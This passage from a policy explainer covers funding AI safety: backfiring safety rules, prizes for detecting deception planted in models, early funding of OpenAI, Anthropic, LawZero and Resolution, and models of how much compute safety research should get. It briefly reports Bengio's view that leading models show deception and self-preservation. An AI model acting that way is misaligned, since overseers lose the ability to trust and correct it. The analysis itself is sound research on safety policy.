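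| Firm must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and firm must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the provider invests in safety because the firm wouldn't make up for it if the provider didn't. If a rule requires the firm to reach a safety level of 0.38, the provider can stop investing and rely on the firm to comply, and final safety falls by about a quarter. A rule below 0.375 changes nothing, because the provider then earns more by continuing to invest. A rule above 0.5 can't reduce safety, because it requires more than the companies were already achieving.

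When rules bind both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. They couldn't have reached this result with an informal promise, because once the provider had added 0.5, the firm would have earned more by adding 0.25 than by keeping its promise.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, there is always some weak rule on the specialist firm that backfires if the two companies share the revenue. They also solved nearly 50,000 cases in which companies chose both performance and safety, and found the same problem with rules just below the existing safety level. But *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds no backfiring from minimum standards, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Officials should check whether a weak rule could backfire rather than assume that it normally will.

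Suppose the official gives compute to a start-up that adapts another company's model, on condition that the product passes a safety test. If the product would have passed anyway, the condition adds nothing. If many start-ups face the same easy test, the model's supplier may leave more of the safety work to them. The official should find out what applicants and their suppliers already do, and set the standard above that. When a start-up and its supplier apply together, both should have duties under the agreement. A single small grant is unlikely to change how much safety work a large supplier does if that supplier isn't part of the agreement.

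### Prizes and advance purchase commitments

Funders can also pay for results and let developers decide how to achieve them. A prize pays whoever achieves a stated result. An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product at an agreed price if somebody makes one that meets a stated standard.

Both need a definition of success that the funder can set before the work starts and check afterwards. For example, it could train 100 AI models, hide deceptive behaviour in half of them, and offer a prize for a method that finds at least 45 of the 50 while wrongly flagging no more than two of the others. Anyone could check the score. But a method that finds deception planted by the funder might miss deception that arises by itself. A prize for "making advanced AI safer" would be much harder to write, because there is no agreed way to measure that.

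If a project fails, the funder bears the loss under a grant, and the researchers bear it under a prize. Suppose a project costs £2m and has a one in four chance of success. A prize, paid only if the project succeeds, must be at least £8m for the researchers to break even on average. If they have to borrow the £2m for three years at 15 per cent interest, the prize must be more than £12m.

Many good applicants could not take that risk, however large the prize. At $2.50 a GPU-hour, the non-profit laboratory in the official's pile would have to find $750,000 for compute, plus staff pay, before it could win anything, while the largest company could start immediately. A prize can reward researchers for benefits to others, but it doesn't help them pay upfront costs. Trout considers public grants essential for exploratory safety research partly because of those costs.

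The best-known advance purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia and meningitis in young children. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5bn to help poor countries buy them. To qualify, a vaccine had to cover the strains behind at least 60 per cent of invasive cases in the region. Manufacturers agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years, and the fund added $3.50 for roughly the first fifth of the doses. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, 15 per cent of the yearly target of 200 million, so each could receive 15 per cent of the fund, or $225m.

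The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the scheme in 2020. By then three companies had developed suitable vaccines and more than 150 million children had received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of those children would presumably have received a vaccine without the scheme. GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished developing their vaccines when the donors made their promise, so the money did more to expand supply than to pay for discovery. The third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, joined about ten years later, after developing its vaccine with help from Gates Foundation grants.

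The vaccine scheme is an encouraging precedent for AI safety products that a buyer can specify, such as a tool that monitors AI agents. Government departments could promise to buy a set number of licences for any tool that passes an independent test. Sovereign AI's contracts for agent security already use public purchasing in a similar way. The vaccine scheme is a much weaker precedent for basic research, where nobody can yet describe the finished product.

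A prize that goes only to the first team also creates a small race. The funder can reduce this problem by paying every team that meets the standard before a deadline, or by dividing the money among several intermediate results. Smaller, earlier payments also help poorer teams take part.

### What if the funder can't see what developers do?

The main objection to paying for safe conduct is that outsiders can't see much of it. A company can publish a careful safety plan and still ignore a worrying test result when a release date approaches.

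The models mostly assume that unsafe conduct will be detected and penalized. In the race with rewards and penalties, developers see each other's moves before the next round and never wrongly accuse a safe rival. Han and colleagues say their results also hold if unsafe developers sometimes get caught and lose a round's earnings, but this adds another chance of detection and doesn't show what happens when rivals fail to notice unsafe play. Laufer and colleagues assume that companies comply or face strict penalties.

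The single-round game shows roughly how much poor detection would raise the payment needed for safe play. The payment has to make up for the 0.3 that a developer can gain by playing unsafe. If the funder never makes mistakes, any payment above 0.3 is enough. If it wrongly pays half of unsafe developers, the payment must be above 0.6. If it wrongly pays nine in ten, the payment must be above 3, which is three times what a safe developer earns in a round against a safe rival. If it can't tell safe developers from unsafe ones at all, everyone gets the money, and the payment becomes an ordinary subsidy.

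Wrongly denying the payment to safe developers also weakens the incentive. If 80 per cent of safe developers and 50 per cent of unsafe ones receive the payment, acting safely raises a developer's chance of receiving it by only 30 percentage points, so the payment has to be above 1.

Paying for safe conduct works better when the conditions are easy to check. A funder can fairly easily verify that a company has published a result or let outside testers examine a model before release, but it is hard to verify that the company is "careful". Auditing how recipients use their compute can provide further evidence. Companies may concentrate on whatever the funder can see and neglect the rest, so easily checked conditions are useful only if they are closely tied to safety.

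These arguments favour different terms for different applicants. The university group isn't in the race and can't pay for its experiment in advance, so the official could give it the 60,000 hours. The young company could receive 100,000 of its 800,000 hours at first, and more only after independent testers had confirmed that its early models were easier to control. The largest company can afford the risk of failure, so if the official supports it at all, the support should be a payment for a finished safety result that other developers can use.

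## What happened when funders backed developers founded for safety?

Donors and investors have put large sums into AI developers whose founders set out to make the technology safe. OpenAI and Anthropic became rivals at the frontier, while the younger LawZero and Resolution are non-profit laboratories that want to stay out of the commercial race. These four cases can't settle whether such support makes AI safer, because nobody knows what would have happened without the money. They do show what the funders hoped to achieve and how far they succeeded.

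### Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, announced that it would give OpenAI $10m a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee work on safety and governance.

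OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the foundation expected to benefit mainly from its partnership with OpenAI and less from the work its money paid for.

Open Philanthropy reasoned that AI might transform the world within 20 years, and that if it did, a few organisations at the front of the field would influence events far more than groups that only studied the risks. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the most likely to be among them. A funder that worked closely with one of them could press for alignment research, help make the subject respectable and respond to unforeseen events. Open Philanthropy was willing to spend a lot for a fairly small chance of a very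 large effect.

The funder planned to assess after three years whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing risk, or whether the funder's involvement was moving OpenAI in that direction. It did not publish a list of safety work that OpenAI had to do in exchange.

The two organisations also had close personal ties. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano. Open Philanthropy talked to other laboratories and safety groups before deciding, but two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI, the applicant. The foundation disclosed all these ties.

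*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI something besides the $30m. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI didn't much need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the foundation's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

The effect of the board seat is unclear. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funded the grant, has written that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that there might be legal limits on saying more, and that one director's influence is hard to establish.

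Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. Moskovitz concluded that it is very hard to remove someone from power without clear proof of wrongdoing.

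OpenAI had also found much richer backers. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control and took $1bn from Microsoft. In October 2025 it reorganised that company and removed the cap on what investors could earn. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's board but owns only about a quarter of it.

Karnofsky defended the grant in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI probably cared more about the risks than whichever company would have taken its place. He is not a neutral judge, because he arranged the grant and, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes, now works at Anthropic.

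### Did the grant help OpenAI move faster?

Moskovitz doubts it. He thinks there is practically no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the foundation's money, since its first backers had already promised up to $1bn. He thinks it would more likely have run short of money earlier and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of the for-profit company, or that the first backers might have given more. He even hopes that the foundation's involvement slowed OpenAI down.

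Open Philanthropy's $30m grant to OpenAI was small compared with the $1bn OpenAI had been promised, but promised money may not arrive. According to Pirate Wires, Resolution's $160m is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched, which puts Musk's gift at about $40m. By that measure, Open Philanthropy was a major donor. An extra $10m a year could have paid for experiments that OpenAI would otherwise have skipped, and one successful experiment can change a laboratory's direction. Moskovitz replies that the grant would have mattered only if OpenAI had been unable to raise $30m elsewhere on any terms, which he finds unlikely.

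If he is right, the grant did little harm, but it probably also gave the foundation little bargaining power, because an organisation that doesn't need a donor's money can ignore the donor's advice. Moskovitz remembers Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation to join in, with no hard feelings if the foundation refused.

### Anthropic's first investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with several former OpenAI colleagues. They did so partly because they thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, led a first investment of $124m in May 2021, joined by Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

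Anthropic (2021) planned to spend the money on compute-intensive research to make large AI systems that people could steer, understand and rely on. It also said it wanted to build more capable systems and eventually release them, so the investors knew they were paying for capability research as well as safety research.

Tallinn regards AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and said he invested in it to "displace money that doesn't care". Well-known AI researchers can usually find investors, so if he had stayed away, a venture capital firm with no interest in safety might have taken his place. If there was a 90 per cent chance that others would have supplied the whole $124m, his round added an expected $12.4m to the AI race, while the shares still went to people who worried about safety. If the chance was 50 per cent, it added an expected $62m.

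Tallinn argued for giving a seat on Anthropic's board to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his concerns, rather than taking one himself. He had been an early backer of DeepMind and had sat on its board himself, but Google bought the company in 2014.

An early investor has little say over who funds a company's later growth. At Anthropic, too, other investors soon put in more money than Tallinn had. Within a year the company announced that it had raised another $580m in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and a court later convicted him of fraud. By the spring of 2023 Google had invested a further $300m. The round that Tallinn led made up about an eighth of the roughly $1bn from these three investments.

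### A better example or one more competitor?

Supporters of Anthropic argue that a careful developer needs to be at the frontier, where it can study the most capable models directly and show rivals that precautions are affordable. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to criticise and correct its own answers using written principles. Tallinn said in 2023 that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited because of safety concerns, and he considered the company the most safety-conscious of the leading developers.

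Anthropic may also have influenced what other companies publish. In September 2023 it released a policy that tied its safeguards to the dangerous abilities of its models. OpenAI published a similar plan that December, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and by 2025 a dozen companies had one. This timing fits the claim that Anthropic set an example, but governments were also asking for such plans at the time. Companies can also easily change their plans, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause.

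Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude did less to slow the industry. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Anthropic was still holding Claude back. Anthropic released it in March 2023.

The main argument against backing Anthropic is that it added a competitor. Tallinn himself told Semafor that it was great to have a developer focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation". In the older race model by Armstrong and colleagues, at the values used earlier, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two fully hostile teams that don't know how able anyone is. A third team raises it to 67 per cent. To bring it back to 50, the newcomer would have to reduce hostility among all three by a third. The model treats all teams as alike, so it leaves out the possibility that the newcomer is unusually careful, but it does show how much good a new entrant may have to do to offset the risk it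 adds by entering.

By 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded hadn't signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic said it does not sign petitions. Tallinn now wanted governments to cap the compute that anyone could use to train a model. His judgement deserves some weight because it goes against his own investments, but not signing a letter is weak evidence of how a company behaves.

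Anthropic has since become a very large competitor, with more revenue than OpenAI in 2026 and huge commitments for computing capacity. Its growth must have increased demand for chips and researchers and given OpenAI and Google another reason to hurry. Whether the 2021 investment caused any of this depends on whether venture capitalists would have provided the money instead.

Moskovitz, who observes Anthropic's board meetings, is undecided about the underlying problem. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, he said that even research into how models work can help create dangerous capabilities. He also said that researchers would describe GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as the race's "starting gun". OpenAI released it during Open Philanthropy's three-year grant. Dario Amodei, known as a safety researcher, helped push OpenAI's work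 on language models forward.

This suggests that much of the acceleration came from the research. People who were sincerely worried about AI found a way to make it more capable, and commercial investors then paid to develop it further. The early safety funding was probably too small and too easy to replace to have caused the race. It also didn't give the funders a way to slow the race.

### LawZero

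Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build AI away from commercial pressures. He thought the leading models were showing signs of deception and self-preservation. LawZero (2025) said it would put safety before commercial demands and design systems to be safe from the start.

According to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*, LawZero began with nearly $30m from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Fortune (2025) reported a similar total. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy had backed the earlier companies before supporting this non-profit alternative. Bengio said he doubted that companies such as OpenAI would keep to their original missions.

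AISI's Alignment Project later gave LawZero a grant, which shows that AISI's reviewers thought LawZero's system of hypotheses and checks was worth testing. The grant isn't evidence that the system works or could compete with ordinary AI models on price and usefulness.

That second question matters because $30m is about 6 per cent of the estimated $500m cost of training one frontier model. LawZero can develop and test its design on smaller models. If it then has to try the design at full scale, it will need far more money or a partner that already has the chips, and it may come under the same pressures as OpenAI did.

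### Resolution

Resolution has a narrower purpose. It plans to study how to align very capable AI, and has ruled out large training runs of its own. Its founders come mainly from Timaeus, a non-profit research group, and from AISI's alignment team. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads the research. He told Reed (2026) that he expected a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, which means good behaviour in today's models might not last.

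Resolution wants stronger reasons than test results to expect a model to stay safe in untested situations. One approach is to prove that a training method, given enough time and data, reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. Researchers have such proofs for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Resolution doesn't expect to produce one for neural networks. It hopes to prove results under simplifying assumptions, then change how people train real models so that the assumptions are closer to true.

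Other teams will study how a model's behaviour develops during training and how to estimate the chance of rare failures. The founders think progress on one problem could fill gaps in another, which is partly why they want everyone in one organisation. They also plan to use AI models to do much of the research, with proofs and experiments to catch the models' mistakes. They say each of these approaches could fail, and that automation may not work in time.

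Coefficient Giving made $52m of the grant depend on Resolution's hiring and compute needs rather than on safety results. Resolution doesn't explain why, but its plans suggest a reason. It started with a handful of founders and wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. If it hires slowly, it won't need the full grant for staff and chips, and Coefficient can spend the rest on somebody else. The unconditional $108m was enough to begin, since Resolution had at first hoped to raise between $100m and $150m.

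Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains why the funder gave so much so early. The funder thinks that AI may transform the world within a few years and that new organisations need time to hire, so money is worth more now than in two years. It also expects other donors to arrive and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. Its commitments for technical AI safety, security and building the field rose from $168m in 2024 to $351m in 2025, and it expected more than $1bn in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

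Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Founders with long records in the field probably need less investigation than strangers, but a quick decision leaves less time to ask whether the same researchers would have done similar work elsewhere. Many of the researchers were already working on alignment at AISI or Timaeus, so the extra safety work is smaller than Resolution's total output. AISI also has to replace the people it lost, who had run the Alignment Project. Their departure probably made a second round of that project less likely.

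The founders acknowledge that the field is short of experienced researchers and that they may worsen the shortage. Resolution pays much more than universities and non-profits normally do. It plans to publish openly, after checking for results that could be misused, and to pass some money on to other groups, which should partly compensate smaller laboratories.

Resolution's funding also departs from Open Philanthropy's thinking in 2017. The foundation was comfortable with the OpenAI grant partly because OpenAI had plenty of other income, and said it was often reluctant to supply too much of a grantee's budget. The foundation, since renamed, is Resolution's only initial funder. It has far more power over Resolution than it ever had over OpenAI, and Resolution could be in serious trouble if the foundation stopped funding it.

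### What the funders could control

| Recipient | First support | Amount | Form | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30m | Grant with a board seat | Commercial frontier developer |
| Anthropic | 2021 | $124m | Purchase of shares | Commercial frontier developer |
| LawZero | 2025 | nearly $30m | Gifts from several donors | Non-profit laboratory |
| Resolution | 2026 | $108m, plus up to $52m | Grant, partly conditional | Non-profit laboratory |

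The table covers the grant or investment round discussed here, which was not always the recipient's first funding. It does not show that funders should choose non-profits, because OpenAI was a non-profit when Open Philanthropy backed it, and the two laboratories in the table have had much less time to change. The cost of the work may be a better guide than legal form. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to train the most capable models, which soon cost more than donors could pay, so they turned to investors and customers. Resolution can do useful work with smaller experiments and paid access to other companies' models.

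Resolution also depends on the companies. It may need their permission, and expensive security, to use the newest models. If its early work succeeds, it wants to raise at least ten times its first target. It expects that new money for the field could come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who get rich when Anthropic goes public. The early bets on these two companies may therefore pay for a good deal of independent safety research, but only if the companies do well. Resolution's founders stayed outside the companies partly so that they could say so loudly if they found that alignment was too hard, but they may have to do that while asking the companies' owners for money.

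An official with a million GPU-hours has much less to offer than any of these funders had. At $2.50 an hour, the 800,000 hours the young company wants are worth $2m, a fifteenth of what Open Philanthropy paid for its place at OpenAI. The non-profit laboratory could finish its experiment with the 300,000 hours it asked for. The young company will need much more compute after its first model, and whoever pays for that will have more influence over the company than the official.

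## How much compute should go to safety, and what should give way?

To do much more safety research, the largest AI companies will have to use mostly their own compute, because public pools are too small. Proposals for how much they should set aside are hard to compare because each is a percentage of a different total. For example, if a company promised 20 per cent of the compute it had at the time, and its compute has since grown tenfold, it could keep its promise with 2 per cent of what it has now.

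### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It committed 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work over four years.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never got close to that amount. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI reviewed its much smaller allocation every quarter, and that managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year after announcing it. Tech Brew, summarising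 a 2026 report in the New Yorker, put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. The company has since maintained that it is keeping the commitment, which it interprets as covering safety work across the company. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI never published a way to calculate the 20 per cent. One source told Kahn that even the team didn't know whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. If the last of these was the plan, the New Yorker's figure would have been consistent with it when the team closed.

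A funder that wants such a promise from a company could ask for a fixed number of GPU-hours each quarter, on a named type of chip, for a named team. As the company grew, the hours would become a smaller share of its compute, but everyone would know whether the team had received them.

### A third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), later published in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They described this as comparable to what these bodies spend on capabilities. They did not calculate how much risk it would remove, so the figure is best read as a judgement about priorities.

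They contrast it with an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. Publications are a poor guide to budgets, since companies keep much of their research private and one paper may cost a thousand times as much as another. Anthropic's figures are closer to what a funder needs. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* reports the company's estimate, based on rough labels, that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Anthropic would have to raise that share more than fivefold to reach a third.

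A third of research compute is less than a third of all compute, because companies also use chips to serve customers. Suppose a company puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. Research takes 55 per cent, and a third of that is about 18 per cent of the company's total compute.

The proposed third also covers more than protection against catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues include supervising AI, understanding its inner workings, testing for dangerous abilities and defending against misuse, as well as work on bias, the values of different populations and reliability in new situations. A company could meet part of the target with reliability work that its customers already pay for. The researchers also point out that training bigger models won't solve these problems by itself, so part of the budget would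 have to pay for people and new ideas.

Reserving a third for safety would be a large change for public funders. UKRI's open access call reserved nothing for safety. A third of its compute would have been about 2.7 million GPU-hours, more than the official's five applicants want in total.

### What is it worth to reduce the risk?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) bases its estimate on the value of the lives at stake instead of existing budgets. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10m when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output of about $85,000 per person. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, it could be worth spending 5 to 10 per cent of national income a year to remove it.

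Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly by limiting their own activity, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He accepts that the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and few people think the response was ideal.

Money spent on safety may not remove the risk, so the model includes how well it works. At the best level of spending:

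s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With deliberately low values of η = 0.01, δ = 1 per cent and v = 180, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, so s is also about 1.8 per cent.

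The full model gives much larger numbers. In its baseline, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, taking the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent. Even at that price, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

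| Change to the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5m | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In 65 per cent of the runs it was best to spend at least 1 per cent, but in 33 per cent it was best to spend nothing.

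Spending nothing is best when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the baseline, the first dollar buys roughly three dollars' worth. If spending were five times less effective, it would buy only 60 cents' worth, and the best budget would be zero. The case for a huge budget therefore depends on how effective spending is, which nobody has measured. Jones let effectiveness range from zero to removing almost all of the removable risk in a year, which acknowledges the uncertainty but doesn't reduce it.

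Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), reach a similarly large figure by a different method. They find that, even at the low end of experts' risk estimates, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid the danger. They assume the payment makes AI completely safe, so 10 per cent is the most that complete safety is worth at that low estimate, and a programme that removes only some of the risk would be worth less.

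A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten) raised a more basic objection. People who work on AI risk often accuse each other of making the problem worse, and the commenter feared that spending $100bn a year might do more harm than good. Jones's model excludes this possibility, because in it more spending always reduces risk. The early funding of OpenAI and Anthropic is a reason to take the objection seriously.

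In slides from August 2025, Jones settled on a far smaller sum that he considers easy to justify, a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or about $100bn. This is more than 600 times the extra £120m for AISI, and about a seventh of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. The $100bn covers every way of reducing the risk, including slower development and a focus on narrow uses such as medicine, so only part would buy compute for safety research.

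He ends both the paper and the slides by asking whether governments should tax GPUs and spend the revenue on safety research, but he doesn't answer. Raising $100bn from $500bn of chip sales would take a 20 per cent tax, even if nobody bought fewer chips or moved their data centres abroad. A tax would also make compute more expensive for every developer. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, that makes AI more dangerous if the safety-performance trade-off is weak, and the research would first have to offset that harm.

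### Should customers or capability research give way?

A company that spends more compute on safety has to take it from something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether to take it from customers or capability research. As in his race model, development takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI. But this model has only one company, whose compute doubles every six months, and a regulator decides how to divide that compute. At the start, 50 per cent goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers.

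The regulator wants the lowest possible chance of catastrophe, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No new capability may arrive more than a year late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company.

Half of safety learning in the model needs no compute of its own, since the company learns from studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. If safety's share is s per cent, the speed of learning compared with the starting point is:

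½ + ½ × √(s/5)

Doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by about a fifth. Whatever the company learns reduces all later danger by the same proportion.

Taking the compute from customers does not delay new capabilities, but customers get less service until development ends. If the compute comes from capability research instead, each percentage point delays the end of development by 0.11 months, or just over three days. The delay gives safety research more time before each dangerous level of capability, but the company also spends longer at each level. In the baseline, the extra research time matters more than the longer exposure, so a point taken from capability research reduces danger by 25 per cent more than a point taken from customers.

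But the delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for more compute, because once development ends the company can move its chips from capability research to serving customers. The wait for compute matters only if customers could use the extra chips. The table shows the effect of giving safety one more percentage point of compute when it already has 14.8 per cent and customers have 35.2 per cent.

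| Where the extra point comes from | Danger removed | Services lost | Danger removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers could later use all its chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers could later use none of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

The units matter only for comparing sources of compute. Taking chips from customers sacrifices less than taking them from capability research if customers could later use all the chips, and more if they could use none.

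Whether capability research should also give up compute for safety depends on how much better off customers will be when development ends. Gan assumes that the value of customers' services grows with the square root of their compute. If their share rises from 35.2 to 95 per cent, their services improve by √(95/35.2) − 1, or 64 per cent; if it rises only to 45 per cent, they improve by 13 per cent. Taking compute from customers loses as much value as taking it from capability research when the improvement is 34 per cent, which corresponds to a customer share of 63.5 per cent. If customers could use more than that share of the company's compute after development ends, the compute for safety should come from them now. If they could use less, some should come from capability research as well.

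### Spending early

If the extra compute comes from customers, the timing matters a lot. All the plans below that add safety compute reduce customer services by the same amount, and none delays development.

| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for the first 30% of progress in capability, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by halfway | 51.0% |

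Early safety research protects against everything that comes later, while research near the end has little danger left to reduce. The company also gives up less by diverting compute from customers early, when its models are still weak and it has fewer chips. The plan that changes safety's share of compute only once gets almost all of the benefit, and an auditor could check it more easily than a plan with many steps.

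The best of these plans lowers a starting risk of 75 per cent to 51 per cent, and a starting risk of 25 per cent to 14 per cent. In both cases it cuts the total danger, H, by almost half, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15. Gan gets H by adding up the danger at each moment, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The same cut would lower a starting risk of 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

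When customers lose only 11.5 per cent of their services, letting the regulator cut capability research as well as customers' compute adds less than one percentage point to the benefit. It adds more when society is willing to give up more. If the limit is 69.1 per cent and customers could later use all the freed chips, the best plan that takes compute only from customers leaves a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a plan that also slows capability research leaves 21 per cent. By then, customers have so little compute that taking more would harm them greatly.

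### Which assumptions matter most?

These percentages depend on assuming that the risk is 75 or 25 per cent and that safety research works as well as Gan supposes, so they are not forecasts. The 75 per cent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, as it does in the race model, and that group has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. Gan worked out the strength of safety research from another of the group's figures, by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40 per cent. The paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used an AI model to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and says that he checked the output himself.

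The length of development hardly affects who should give up compute, but it greatly affects the risk. If development takes 36 months and the starting risk is still 75 per cent, the best customer-funded plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 25 per cent instead of 51, because safety research has twice as long to build up.

The answer about which activity should give up compute is less robust. It changes if capability research already takes a larger share of compute, because cutting that share by one percentage point then causes a shorter delay. Above a share of 64 per cent, capability research should give up compute even if customers could later use all of its chips. Anthropic's stock-market filing suggests that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan therefore concludes that the company should free compute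 for extra safety work by slowing its capability research. But the 73 per cent also includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the true research share could be below 64 per cent. By one estimate, OpenAI's research share was only about half in 2025.

How people value AI services matters even more. If their value grows with compute to the power of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the threshold rises from 63.5 to 240 per cent. Customers can never have more than 100 per cent, so capability research should always give up compute. If the power is 0.75, the threshold falls to 43 per cent, and customers should give up compute even when they could use none of the freed chips. Gan treats the power as a choice about how to value services because he has no good long-run measurement of it.

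A regulator that has to fix the shares in advance has the most trouble when safety research also advances capability. Gan tries 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten without this spillover, a fixed share does almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge, with a difference of at most 0.15 percentage points when customers lose 11.5 per cent of services. With spillover, the difference can reach 5.9 points, assuming customers could later use all the freed chips. In this model at least, a regulator would gain more from learning whether safety projects speed up capability than from learning how productive those projects are.

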